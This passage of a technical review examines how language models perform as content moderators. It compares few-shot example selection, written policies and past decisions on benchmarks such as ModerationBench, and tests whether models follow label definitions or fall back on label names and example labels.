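Adding more examples made almost no difference. With the best selector, GPT-4o-mini scored 78.2% with eight examples and 78.1% with 14. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that eight were enough to cover everything in a short video title. Longer posts may need more. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025), which tested models on detecting cognitive impairment from speech, likewise reports that larger models levelled off after about six examples. Putting the most similar example last helped the two GPT models, while Mistral and Llama 2 did better when the examples stayed in the order the selector had picked them.

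Forcing the retrieved examples to contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless videos generally lowered accuracy. An imbalance in a retrieved set is evidence about the new video, so this result need not contradict the early work on majority label bias. If five of the six most similar past videos were harmful, the new one probably is too. Balancing the set hides this and replaces close matches with more distant ones. A fixed set has the same mix of labels whatever the new post contains, so an imbalance there is not evidence about the post.

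### Swapping one retrieved example

Similarity is an imperfect guide to which example will help. Wen and colleagues trained a small model to leave the retrieved examples unchanged, delete one, or replace one with another from a short list of candidates. They rewarded the small model whenever Llama-3-8B answered correctly with the resulting set.

With only one example in the prompt, the choice is whether to keep the most similar example or swap it for another. Making this choice raised average accuracy from 81.2% to 88.1% across three datasets and four models.

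| Dataset | Random example | Most similar example | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC (types of question) | 19.1% | 64.3% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia (topics) | 28.9% | 89.0% | 94.9% |
| Banking77 (customers' questions) | 4.3% | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Average | 17.4% | 81.2% | 88.1% |

With four examples in the prompt, the editor's average gain across TREC, DBPedia and Banking77 was three points. The gain was only 0.3 points on Banking77, the one dataset of the three that the editor had not trained on, so a forum with its own policy would do better to train such an editor on its own decisions than to use one trained on other data. On two further tests with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 4.4 points.

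Wen and colleagues also measured how much a perfect editor could improve accuracy. Starting from four examples, they used the answer key to pick the best single change for each TREC question, which raised accuracy by 16.8 points for one model and 26.0 for another. Some of this gain is luck, because each question has about 50 possible changes and a few will produce the right answer by chance. The trained editor gained 7.4 and 8.2 points on the same tests.

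### Pairs of posts that differ in one feature

Retrieval finds past posts that resemble the new one, but those posts may be far from the boundary between labels. A contrast pair is two nearly identical posts with different labels, so only the deciding feature can explain the difference. OpenAI and ROOST similarly advise putting examples on both sides of the boundary.

Suppose a forum defines harassment as attacking an identifiable person or urging others to pester them, but allows criticism of people's work. Its prompt could include these three pairs.

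| Allowed | Harassment | Deciding feature |
|---|---|---|
| "People who park like that are pathetic." | "Dana, people who park like you are pathetic." | Whether the insult has an identifiable target |
| "Dana, your review is worthless." | "Dana, you are worthless." | Whether the attack is on the work or the person |
| "Dana handles refunds. Message her if yours is late." | "Dana handles refunds. Message her until she quits." | Whether the post urges people to pester her |

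The first pair shows that an insult alone isn't harassment. A model that saw only the harassing half might learn to flag the word "pathetic". The second pair shows that a name and a harsh word together aren't enough either, which makes the model less likely to flag blunt reviews. The third pair shows that harassment doesn't require an insult, since neither post contains one. A real set should use several names, or the model may associate the name Dana with harassment.

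If the forum replaces the three allowed posts with three more cases of harassment, all six examples name a person and carry the same label. The review of Dana's work is closer to "Dana, you are worthless" than to anything the prompt allows, so the model is more likely to flag it. Majority label bias also raises the score of every post, including those that resemble none of the examples.

A rough calculation shows how much the bias alone could matter. Zhao and colleagues found that such biases usually amount to a simple shift in the model's scores. Suppose that the all-violating set multiplies the odds of "harassment" by four. If *p* is the probability the model would have given with the three pairs, the new probability is

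*p*′ = 4*p* / (1 − *p* + 4*p*)

This reaches 50% when *p* is 20%, so a forum that flags posts above 50% has in effect lowered its threshold to 20%. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 posts, 50 are harassment. Six of those and 45 of the allowed posts fall between 20% and 50%.

| | Three contrast pairs | Six violations |
|---|---|---|
| Harassing posts flagged (of 50) | 40 | 46 |
| Allowed posts flagged (of 950) | 15 | 60 |
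| Flag rate | 5.5% | 10.6% |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The flag rate nearly doubles, and most of the additional flags are wrong. If the forum wanted higher recall, it could lower its threshold and keep the allowed examples. The factor of four is invented, and the bias may be smaller in current models than in GPT-3. A forum can measure the bias by classifying the same posts with each set of examples and comparing flag rates.

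Contrast pairs don't remove recency bias, because if each pair ends with the harassing post, the whole set does too. Running the test again with the order reversed shows whether order affects a given model's judgements.

### Turning similar cases into a written rule

An operator can have a model write a rule stating what the examples have in common, and then judge the new post by that rule instead of inferring the pattern itself. A moderator can read and correct the rule, which is harder to do with six examples alone.

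*CHAIRO* (2026) describes a moderation model, based on Qwen3-8B, that works this way. Its developers trained it in three stages:

1. For each labelled training post, the software retrieves similar posts by embedding, and the model writes an explanation of the verdict that draws on them. Fine-tuning on these explanations teaches the model to come up with similar cases itself.
2. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads each post with its similar cases and writes a rule that covers them.
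3. A second round of fine-tuning teaches the model to write out a rule, a similar case and its reasoning before the verdict.

When the finished model judges a new post, it makes up a similar case from what it learned in training instead of looking up a real decision. The developers compared the model with three alternatives on a dataset covering politics, pornography, violence, gambling and bias.

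| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on explanations without rules | 83.9 |
| Fine-tuning with rules written from single posts | 84.7 |
| Retrieving similar posts, writing a rule, then judging | 86.9 |
| CHAIRO | 89.2 |

A rule written from a single post added less than a point, so a rule apparently needs to be based on several cases. But the rules account for only a small part of CHAIRO's lead. Without the rule-writing and second round of fine-tuning, the model still scored 88.0, 4.1 points above fine-tuning on ordinary explanations. The rules added another 1.2 points. Replacing the similar posts in the first stage with random ones lowered the score by more, 2.3 points.

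The retrieval pipeline is closest to what an operator could build from prompts, but its result is less certain. On a second dataset, Aegis, retrieval raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 only from 52.9 to 54.7, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 61.6 and CHAIRO reached 68.0. Even CHAIRO scored only 40.7 on harassment.

The developers also gave the rules to a different model. Its F1 was 88.7 with rules based on similar cases and 75.1 with rules from single posts, and three experienced annotators preferred the rules based on similar cases in 85% of comparisons. The F1 figure may overstate how good the rules are. One sample rule begins "This example indirectly constitutes discrimination", which states the verdict on the post, so a model only has to copy it. A reusable rule would have to describe a type of post without mentioning the one under review, and a fair test would apply it to posts that weren't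 used to write it.

### Whether reasoning models still gain from examples

In several recent experiments, examples made reasoning models perform worse, though on tasks quite unlike moderation. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), one worked solution in the prompt lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. Those examples contained long chains of reasoning, whereas a moderation example can be just a post and a label. Written explanations can help small models without built-in reasoning. In the speech-screening test, adding them to the examples raised F1, most for Llama 3B and Ministral 8B.

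*Absurd World* (2026) found that examples lowered scores on logic puzzles with altered rules, and its researchers couldn't explain why. The reasoning models had solved every puzzle without examples, so their scores couldn't have improved. *TransMode-LLM* (2026), which had models predict how people would travel, found that examples helped in most cases. Some models did better without examples, even though the researchers favoured examples by comparing each model's result without any to its best result with up to ten. The researchers suggest that strong reasoning models may already know enough about the subject.

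Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, tested few-shot examples on text classification, which is closer to moderation. They gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B four examples on five tasks and asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning first. GPT-5.2 improved in all ten comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.6 points, though the smallest gain is only three items in a test of 500. Qwen3-8B's results ranged from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 13.6. On a yes-or-no sarcasm test, examples raised the accuracy of its direct answers from 32% to 44%. To score as low as 32% without examples, it must have heavily favoured one answer.

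Few-shot examples helped GPT-5.2 more when it reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. On irony, they added 3.6 percentage points of accuracy with reasoning and 1.4 without. On sarcasm, they added 3.1 and 1.1. With reasoning, the examples raised irony accuracy from 85.5% to 89.0%, removing about a quarter of the errors. As in moderation, the right answer for irony and sarcasm depends partly on where annotators set the boundary between labels, which a model can't work out by reasoning about the text alone.

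## Written rules and past decisions tested on the same posts

An operator can guide a model with written rules, past decisions or both. In September 2026, Majumdar and colleagues published ModerationBench, a set of nearly 4,000 Bluesky posts, and used it to compare rules with past decisions in vision-language models, which process both images and text.

### The posts and their labels

ModerationBench has four subsets. Bluesky's own system, which combines automatic classifiers with human moderators, had already labelled some of the posts.

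| Subset | Source | Unsafe according to annotators | Flagged by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 posts from the public stream | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | 1,000 posts spread evenly over nine of Bluesky's harm labels | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | 988 unflagged posts that closely resemble moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
| Safe | 1,000 posts from verified organisations | 0% | 0% |

The size of the near-moderated subset comes from the dataset card for *ModerationBench*. The annotators were study authors, not professional moderators, and they saw each post without the conversation around it. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.813, but they initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 they finally judged unsafe.

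Flagging every post in the moderated subset gives an F1 of 0.91, and the leading models scored between 0.91 and 0.93, so this subset is little help in determining which system is best. The random and near-moderated posts are more informative.

### Adding reasons and details to the labels

Majumdar and colleagues divided Bluesky's policy into three parts: label descriptions (242 words), reasons taken from Bluesky's Community Guidelines (1,574 words), and enforcement details (1,198 words). Each model judged the posts with the label descriptions alone, with the descriptions and reasons, with the descriptions and enforcement details, and with all three parts.

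Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its moderators follow, so the team used substitutes. For labels that Bluesky applies automatically, the team had Claude Sonnet turn documentation from Hive, which supplies Bluesky's image classifiers, into policy points. For "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", which human moderators apply, the team added notes that drew on a Bluesky transparency report.

Suppose someone swears at a broken printer. The description of "rude" covers crude language "without constructive purpose", so a model could reasonably flag the post. But the details exempt crude language that doesn't attack a person or group, which makes the post safe.

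On random posts, adding details roughly halved flag rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. Reasons helped less, and mainly with Qwen models. Adding them to the details made some models flag slightly more. Details also helped on near-moderated posts, but less than on random ones. Few verdicts had to change to produce these effects. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, gave 95% of the random posts the same safe or unsafe verdict at every level of detail. The other 5% was about 50 posts, nearly twice the number of unsafe posts in the random set.

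Part of the gain may come from the details matching how the annotators labeled posts. The annotators wrote extra decision rules for figurative threats, political criticism and artistic nudity, and they treated untargeted strong language as safe. The details contain similar exemptions for threats, criticism and crude language, so a model given the details was closer to the annotators' standard, which isn't necessarily the one Bluesky's moderators use.

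With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for Bluesky's system. These scores are consistent with a test set of 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe. The set is probably that size because the models weren't tested on videos. Gemini caught 16 of the 24 unsafe posts, a sample so small that its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 82%.

The comparison also makes Gemini look better than it should. On all 1,000 random posts, the same team's audit, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, found that Bluesky had caught six of 27 unsafe posts with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.36. Bluesky's human moderators also mostly review posts that someone has reported or a system has flagged, whereas Gemini processed every post.

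### Past decisions instead of rules

In the examples arm, the prompt contained the label descriptions, ten posts from Bluesky's past decisions for each of the nine harm labels, and ten safe posts from verified organisations. The team chose examples at random, by similarity to the post under review, or by closeness to the average embedding of all posts with the same label. Examples chosen the third way, which the team calls "prototypical", generally worked best.

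The table compares the full policy with prototypical examples. The counts for random posts are worked back from the published rates.

| Model | Prompt | Unsafe random posts caught (of 24) | False alarms | F1, random | F1, near-moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Full policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Full policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
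| GPT-5.6 Terra | Examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 4 | Full policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 | Examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The difference between Gemini's two scores on random posts comes from a single false alarm. GPT-5.6 and Gemma 4 each had similar F1 scores in both conditions, but with examples they caught more harm and made about twice as many false alarms.

Most other open-weight models did worse with examples than with the full policy. Qwen3.5 flagged about 3% of random posts with the policy and 21.8% with prototypical examples. However, the test put these models at a disadvantage because a prompt with all the examples was too long for them, so the team split it into three calls, covering sexual, graphic and hostile content. The team counted a post as unsafe if any call flagged it. If each call wrongly flagged a different 5% of safe posts, the three together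 would wrongly flag 15%.

Gemma 4 gave moderated posts the same label with rules as with examples 82.4% of the time. In 27 cases it labeled a post safe with the rules and unsafe with the examples, and the annotators agreed with the safe label in 22 of them.

### Why the most similar examples caused over-flagging

Using the most similar past posts as examples gave the worst results. Across ten models, the false positive rate on random posts was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with similar ones. Wrong "rude" labels rose from 523 with prototypical examples to 1,247 with similar ones. Llama 4 Scout flagged 30.9% of the posts from verified organisations.

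The mix of examples probably explains much of this. A post grumbling about a football result would be compared with ten similar posts labelled "rude". The safe examples would all come from news outlets, universities and government agencies, so the prompt would contain no example of harmless grumbling.

Many of the "rude" examples may also be wrong by the annotators' standard. In the audit of Bluesky's system, annotators agreed with only 51% of its "rude" labels and 67% of its "intolerant" ones, so a model that copied these decisions would often be marked wrong. Bluesky's moderators may have been right in some of these cases, because 97% of the "rude" posts were replies and the annotators couldn't see what they were replying to. Harmful posts that Bluesky misses are less of a problem, because the safe examples didn't come from its unflagged posts. But types of harm that it rarely catches will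 be scarce among the unsafe examples.

Similar examples can help when they include harmless posts and the labels come from the same annotators. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) reused 3,689 of the posts, replacing images with written descriptions. They gave Jev, a structured decision model, the five most similar posts, whether safe or unsafe, with their human labels. Jev's F1 rose from 73.2% to 79.1%, and its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. Laya, another structured decision model, became less accurate in one of two answer formats because it flagged too many posts.

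Jev's gain may be larger than it would be on a live platform. Retrieval for a post from a verified organisation will tend to return other posts from verified organisations, all of which are safe in this benchmark. The retrieved labels can therefore reveal which subset a post came from.

Another remedy is to ignore past cases that aren't similar enough. *Case as Judge* describes a system from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu that retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000 and takes a vote among them to choose the label. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts in the vote only if the new post reaches it. The threshold is based on how many violations the case helps catch and how many safe posts it wrongly flags. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human. When the policy changes, staff revise the labels and thresholds in the library instead of rewriting a prompt.

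### Combining rules with past decisions

Majumdar and colleagues didn't test the full policy together with examples, because the prompt would have been too long. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev on two text datasets with both the full list of rules and examples in the prompt. On HateModerate, which uses 41 of Facebook's hate speech policies, adding five past decisions on similar posts raised the share of exactly right answers from 29.4% to 51.6%.

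The gain was smaller on *PluRule* (2026), a benchmark of rules from 1,989 Reddit communities, where the share rose from 48.4% to 53.6%. Always answering "no rules broken" would score 50%. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning scored 55.0% given only the comment and the rules, and 57.7% with the most helpful context. Good results with Bluesky's policy therefore don't guarantee good results with the rules of a small community.

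### What each prompt cost

The example posts often contain images, which makes them expensive to process. The table gives the cost of running each prompt over the whole benchmark.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Label descriptions | $26.21 | $17.00 |
| Descriptions and reasons | $44.76 | $17.69 |
| Descriptions and details | $48.48 | $39.57 |
| Full policy | $40.68 | $62.65 |
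| Random examples | $158.49 | $819.31 |
| Prototypical examples | $112.77 | $2,000.78 |
| Most similar examples | $493.87 | $2,553.04 |

Prototypical examples cost 2.8 times as much as the full policy with Gemini and 32 times as much with GPT-5.6. With Gemini, the full policy cost less than descriptions and details alone because the model reasoned less before answering.

Gemma 4 took 0.95 seconds per post with the full policy and 14.74 seconds with the most similar examples. With prototypical examples, it was about 6.5 times slower than with the full policy. A fixed set of examples can stay in a cache, but a set chosen for each post has to be processed from scratch.

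Gemini's full-policy run, the cheaper approach, cost about one cent per post. Bluesky's *2025 Transparency Report* counts 1.41 billion posts that year, so checking them all at that price would cost about $14 million. The actual cost would probably be lower, because only a sixth of those posts contained photos, videos or other media.

Examples also led Google's filters to block more requests to Gemini. On moderated posts, the filters blocked 11.4% of requests in the examples arm and at most 0.7% in the rules arm.

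### When models read the same policy differently

Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 usually gave the same label under the full policy. To study their disagreements, Majumdar and colleagues asked each model to explain its labels for the moderated posts and quote the rules it had relied on.

One post said that punching Nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie. Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and quoted the rule against promoting violence. Qwen3.5 called it safe and quoted the protection for provocative political commentary. The policy contains both rules but doesn't specify which one applies to a slogan like this.

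The two models quoted the same rules with similar frequency when they agreed on a label (a rank correlation of 0.82), but less so when they disagreed (0.58). Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models interpret the policy differently. That is plausible, but the lower correlation is weak evidence for it, because a model asked to defend the label "porn" will naturally quote the rules on porn. The models also chose their quotations after giving their labels, so the quoted rules may not have caused the labels.

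Two authors then judged each disagreement, choosing Gemma 4's decision, Qwen3.5's, both or neither. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.27 on the decisions and 0.25 on the supporting quotations. Where one model said "rude" and the other "safe", they picked the same option in only 40% of cases. If such posts have a single reference label, one reading counts as an error, even though people who know the policy well can't agree which reading is better.

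### Guard models on the same posts

Majumdar and colleagues also compared two guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, with general-purpose models from the same developers. Llama Guard 4 classified the posts once with its built-in taxonomy and once with Bluesky's label descriptions and details.

| Model | Policy | Random posts flagged | Unsafe random posts caught (of 24) | F1, random | F1, near-moderated | Safe subset flagged |
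|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Its own | 11.5% | 10 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Bluesky's | 7.5% | 12 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Bluesky's | 6.7% | 20 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral | Bluesky's | 34.2% | 23 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Bluesky's | 9.7% | 21 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.6% |

Llama Guard 4 did better with Bluesky's policy, but it still caught far fewer unsafe posts than its base model, Llama 4 Scout. It often classified targeted insults and nudity as safe, although the policy has labels for both. Majumdar and colleagues attribute this to the model's training on a fixed taxonomy.

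The result for Shieldstral is harder to interpret. Majumdar and colleagues treat the Mistral model as its base, but the Mistral model they list has 24 billion parameters, while *Shieldstral* describes a 3-billion-parameter model built on Ministral-3B. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of safety training with the effect of an eightfold difference in size. They also put the whole policy in a field that, during training, held only a short description of the task and its strictness. Finally, they asked Shieldstral a separate question about each post for each of ten labels and flagged the post if any answer scored at least 0.5, which gave the model ten chances to flag it wrongly.

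### Why a 3,014-word policy helped

Bluesky's full policy is about 4,000 tokens long, far more than the 400 to 600 that OpenAI and ROOST found best for gpt-oss-safeguard. But that range is for a single policy, while Bluesky's text covers nine named harms and a residual category. The label descriptions and details together average about 130 words per label, or fewer than 200 tokens. The reasons make up more than half of the full text and added little once the details were included.

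242 words were too few, but nobody tested a carefully shortened version, so the experiment doesn't show that all 3,014 were needed. It seems that some could be cut. On the moderated posts, Gemma 4 quoted only half of the policy's 177 rules, and 40% were quoted by neither Gemma 4 nor Qwen3.5. Some guidelines cover matters such as copyright and ban evasion, which have no label of their own in the benchmark.

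The task was also scored less strictly than SafePyramid's, because the main scores depend only on whether the model calls a post safe or unsafe, not on which rules it lists.

The content of the extra words probably matters more than their number. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, had a language model search the web and expand one-sentence definitions into full policies. They then tested two small models on OpenAI's moderation dataset, giving them the one-sentence definitions, the full policies, or six random examples.

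| Model | One-sentence definition | Six random examples | Expanded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.752 | 0.707 | 0.792 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.810 | 0.741 | 0.831 |

The figures are F1 scores averaged over five types of harm. Both models scored higher with the expanded policies than with the short definitions, while the random examples lowered the scores.

Wu and colleagues also tested policies for advertisements, and shortening the expanded version had mixed effects. For ads making financial claims, F1 was 0.553 with a one-sentence rule, 0.597 with the policy drafted from the web and 0.833 with one written by the company's experts. Those ads depend on the company's own compliance wording and disclaimers, which are unlikely to turn up in a web search.

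## When label names, definitions and examples disagree

Suppose a forum's prompt contains the label "harassment", a definition of harassment and several past posts labelled as harassment. A model that labels a new post correctly may have applied the definition, relied on the usual meaning of "harassment", or copied the label of a similar example. All three normally lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't show which one the model used. They can lead to different answers if the forum rewrites the definition but keeps the old label and examples, and then it matters which one the model uses.

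Definition adherence is the degree to which a model follows the definition it is given, even when that definition conflicts with the model's prior associations with the label. Most of the research on it comes from political science, where researchers classify news reports and party manifestos with a codebook, a written guide much like a moderation policy. Different codebooks often use the same name for different things. Halterman and Keith (2024) point out in *Codebook LLMs* that one project's "protest" category includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while another's excludes them.

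An early version of *Codebook LLMs* puts the two possibilities as formulas. *X* is the text, *C* the codebook and *Y* the label. If the definitions make no difference,

E[*Y* | *C*, *X*] = E[*Y* | *X*]

If they do, some other codebook *C*′ with the same label names would change the expected label:

E[*Y* | *C*, *X*] ≠ E[*Y* | *C*′, *X*]

High accuracy under a single codebook is compatible with both. A test of definition adherence therefore needs at least two versions of the codebook.

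### Tests that change the codebook

Halterman and Keith propose seven tests. The first four in the table need no reference labels, so a team can run them before labelling anything.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Valid labels | Checks that every answer is a label from the codebook | The model can't follow basic instructions or recall the list |
| Definition recovery | Asks for the label of a definition copied from the codebook | It can't find information in the prompt |
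| Example recovery | Asks for the label of an example copied from the codebook | It can't find information in the prompt |
| Order invariance | Reverses or shuffles the categories | Its answers depend on a category's position |
| Exclusion rule | Adds a rule that a category doesn't cover texts about elephants, and a sentence about elephants to the text | It misses specific exceptions or reacts to irrelevant words |
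| Generic labels | Replaces the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | It relies on the names more than the definitions |
| Swapped labels | Gives each definition another category's name | It relies on the names more than the definitions |

Passing the two recovery tests shows only that a model can match identical text. Three of the four small open models that Halterman and Keith tested did well on them, but all four gave different answers when the order of the categories changed. Halterman and Keith ran the last three tests on two of the models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both did poorly on the exclusion rule and were less accurate when the category names were generic or swapped.

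Adding definitions sometimes lowered performance. Without the clarifications, examples and closing reminder in the prompt, Mistral-7B had an F1 of 0.29 with label names alone and 0.20 with names and definitions. It also labelled one article a rally, apparently because the first sentence contained the word "rally", although the text fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

He, Brandt and colleagues (*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, 2026) ran the order, generic-label and swapped-label tests on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to choose one of 15 labels for what one political actor did to another. Vocabulary alone doesn't determine the label, because a hunger strike counts as PROTEST when it takes place, THREATEN when someone announces it and YIELD when it ends. On the full test set, average macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with label names alone to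 0.633 with detailed definitions, rules and examples. The table shows how the models responded to changes in the codebook on 312 of the items.

| Prompt | Accuracy, unchanged codebook | Answers changed by reversing the order | F1, generic labels | F1, swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 25.5% | 0.566 | 0.105 |
| Detailed codebook | 0.619 | 21.2% | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Detailed codebook, reasoning first | 0.642 | 25.6% | 0.625 | 0.152 |
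| Labelled examples without definitions | 0.454 | 35.4% | 0.152 | 0.064 |

Reversing the detailed codebook changed one in five answers, but the corrections and new errors nearly cancelled out. Accuracy moved only from 0.619 to 0.625, so a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the change.

The generic-label scores show that the models could use definitions when the names meant nothing. With swapped names, the models did little better than guessing among 15 labels. In one case, the definition of a threat was labeled AID, but a model given "North Korea threatened to shell the Christmas tree" still answered THREATEN instead of AID.

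In the swapped-label test, however, He and colleagues renamed each entry but left the original names in the instructions, in some definitions and in the sample answers. The models therefore received contradictory guidance, which may have caused part of the collapse, rather than the familiar meanings of the names.

### Which mapping the answers match

In November 2026, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, published the most detailed study of this conflict. They used Halterman and Keith's three datasets: news reports of US protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The original codebook pairs each label ℓ_j with a definition *d_j*. The altered codebook consists of the pairs

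(ℓ_π(*j*), *d_j*), with π(*j*) ≠ *j* for every *j*

where π is a rearrangement that leaves no definition with its own label. If the definition of a riot now belongs to the label TERRORISM, a model that follows the codebook should answer TERRORISM for a report of a riot. An answer of RIOT matches the original mapping.

The team tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts per dataset with ten different rearrangements. The table gives the averages.

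| Dataset | Labels | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Party manifestos | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

Picking labels at random would match the new definition 12.5%, 8.3% and 2.0% of the time, so Mistral-7B's adherence was close to chance. Even a model that always followed the definitions would score well below 100%, because these tasks are hard. With the original codebook, Mistral-7B's F1 was about 0.64 on protests, 0.55 on violence and 0.4 on manifestos.

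Mistral-7B kept the original label for only 21% of the reports from Pakistan, far fewer than if it had simply ignored the definitions. The rearranged definitions seem to have disrupted its answers more than they redirected them. Leftover label names may be part of the reason here too. Mishra and colleagues changed only the label attached to each entry, and the assassination entry in Halterman and Keith's published codebook includes an example with the comment "This is an ASSASSINATION". That comment would contradict the entry's new label.

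Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, followed the new definitions more often on two of the datasets. On 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement, it followed them in 24.5% of cases for both protests and violence, and in 0% for manifestos. It kept the original label in 57.0% of cases for protests, 45.0% for violence and 49.5% for manifestos.

Fine-tuning made models more accurate but did not make them follow the definitions more closely. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset's human labels, then repeated the test. F1 with the original codebook improved in all six combinations of model and dataset. With the rearranged codebooks, the share of answers that kept the original label also rose in all six, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Adherence to the new definitions fell for both models on the protest dataset and rose clearly only for Llama on the manifesto dataset,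 by two points. This would be expected if each label always has the same meaning in training, since a model can then learn the task without using the definitions. Developers who want models to follow changing definitions have to vary the policies during training.

### How much of the gain comes from neighbours' labels

Adding retrieved examples to the codebook prompt also raised Mistral-7B's F1 on the development data, from 0.416 to 0.580 on manifestos and from 0.545 to 0.794 on violence. The examples were the most similar labelled training texts (8 for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for violence).

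To see how much of this gain required a language model, Mishra and colleagues let the retrieved examples vote. This method, called *k*-nearest-neighbour classification, assigns the most common label among the examples and uses no definitions. The share of the gain it recovers is

share = (F1_vote − F1_codebook) / (F1_codebook+examples − F1_codebook)

On the manifesto development data, the vote scored 0.538, so the share is (0.538 − 0.416) / (0.580 − 0.416), or 74%. The share was 75% on the manifesto test data, and 88% and 93% on the two sets of violence data. The researchers left out the protest data because the gain there was too small for a stable ratio.

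The language model improved most on a vote among the retrieved labels when those labels disagreed. On the quarter of manifesto sentences where the top two labels were closest in support, Mistral-7B was right 47.6% of the time and the vote 28.9%. When all the retrieved labels matched, the vote was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral-7B only 83.1%, so the model sometimes gave a different label even when the examples were unanimous and correct.

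The manifesto gain also depended partly on examples from the same document. When the researchers excluded those, Mistral-7B's F1 fell from 0.580 to 0.518. A forum may see a similar effect if it retrieves a user's own earlier posts as examples.

### Changing the labels on the examples

The vote shows that the neighbours' labels contained most of the information needed, but not that the language model used them. To test whether it did, Mishra and colleagues kept the retrieved texts the same and changed their labels. They swapped the definitions of two categories in each dataset: protest and rally, assassination and terrorism, and support for welfare and support for environmental protection. The table gives F1 on the test data. The first three columns of scores count an answer as correct if it follows the new definitions, and the last gives scores for the original codebook with its original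 examples.

| Model | Dataset | New definitions, no examples | New definitions, old example labels | New definitions, relabelled examples | Everything original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Manifestos | 0.325 | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Mistral-7B | Protests | 0.349 | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B | Violence | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Manifestos | 0.420 | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |
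| Llama-3.3-70B | Protests | 0.470 | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Violence | 0.562 | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |

Relabelling the examples to match the new definitions raised F1 by between 0.114 and 0.401. The gain was smallest on manifestos, where fewer than a fifth of the sentences belonged to the two exchanged categories. When the team gave new labels to all the definitions instead of just two, Mistral-7B's average F1 was 0.021 to 0.025 with the old example labels and 0.485 to 0.704 with matching ones.

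In three of the six rows, examples with outdated labels gave worse results than no examples. In the other three they helped, probably because their labels were still correct for the categories that hadn't changed.

Another version of the experiment replaced the category names with neutral identifiers and kept the conflict between the new definitions and the old example labels. On protests, this raised Mistral-7B's F1 from 0.221 to 0.480 and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.279 to 0.454. On violence, it raised each model's F1 by only about 0.03. Familiar names like "protest" and "rally" therefore seem to have caused much of the low F1 on protests, while the old example labels mattered more on violence.

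The researchers also tested the opposite conflict, pairing correct definitions with wrong example labels. They counted how many of the texts that a model had assigned to one of the two swapped categories moved to the other. When Llama-3.3-70B saw only the mislabelled examples, 71% of these answers switched on manifestos and 89% on violence. Adding the correct codebook cut the figure to 9% on manifestos but only to 79% on violence, so operators can't rely on correct definitions to protect against wrong examples.

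### Hate speech and toxicity

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, ran a similar test on HateXplain, a moderation dataset with three labels (hate speech, offensive and normal). Three labels can be paired with three definitions in six ways, only one of which is correct. The researchers tried all six with four models and scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect answers, 0 for chance and negative for answers worse than chance.

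| Model | Correct pairing | Average of the five wrong pairings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 |

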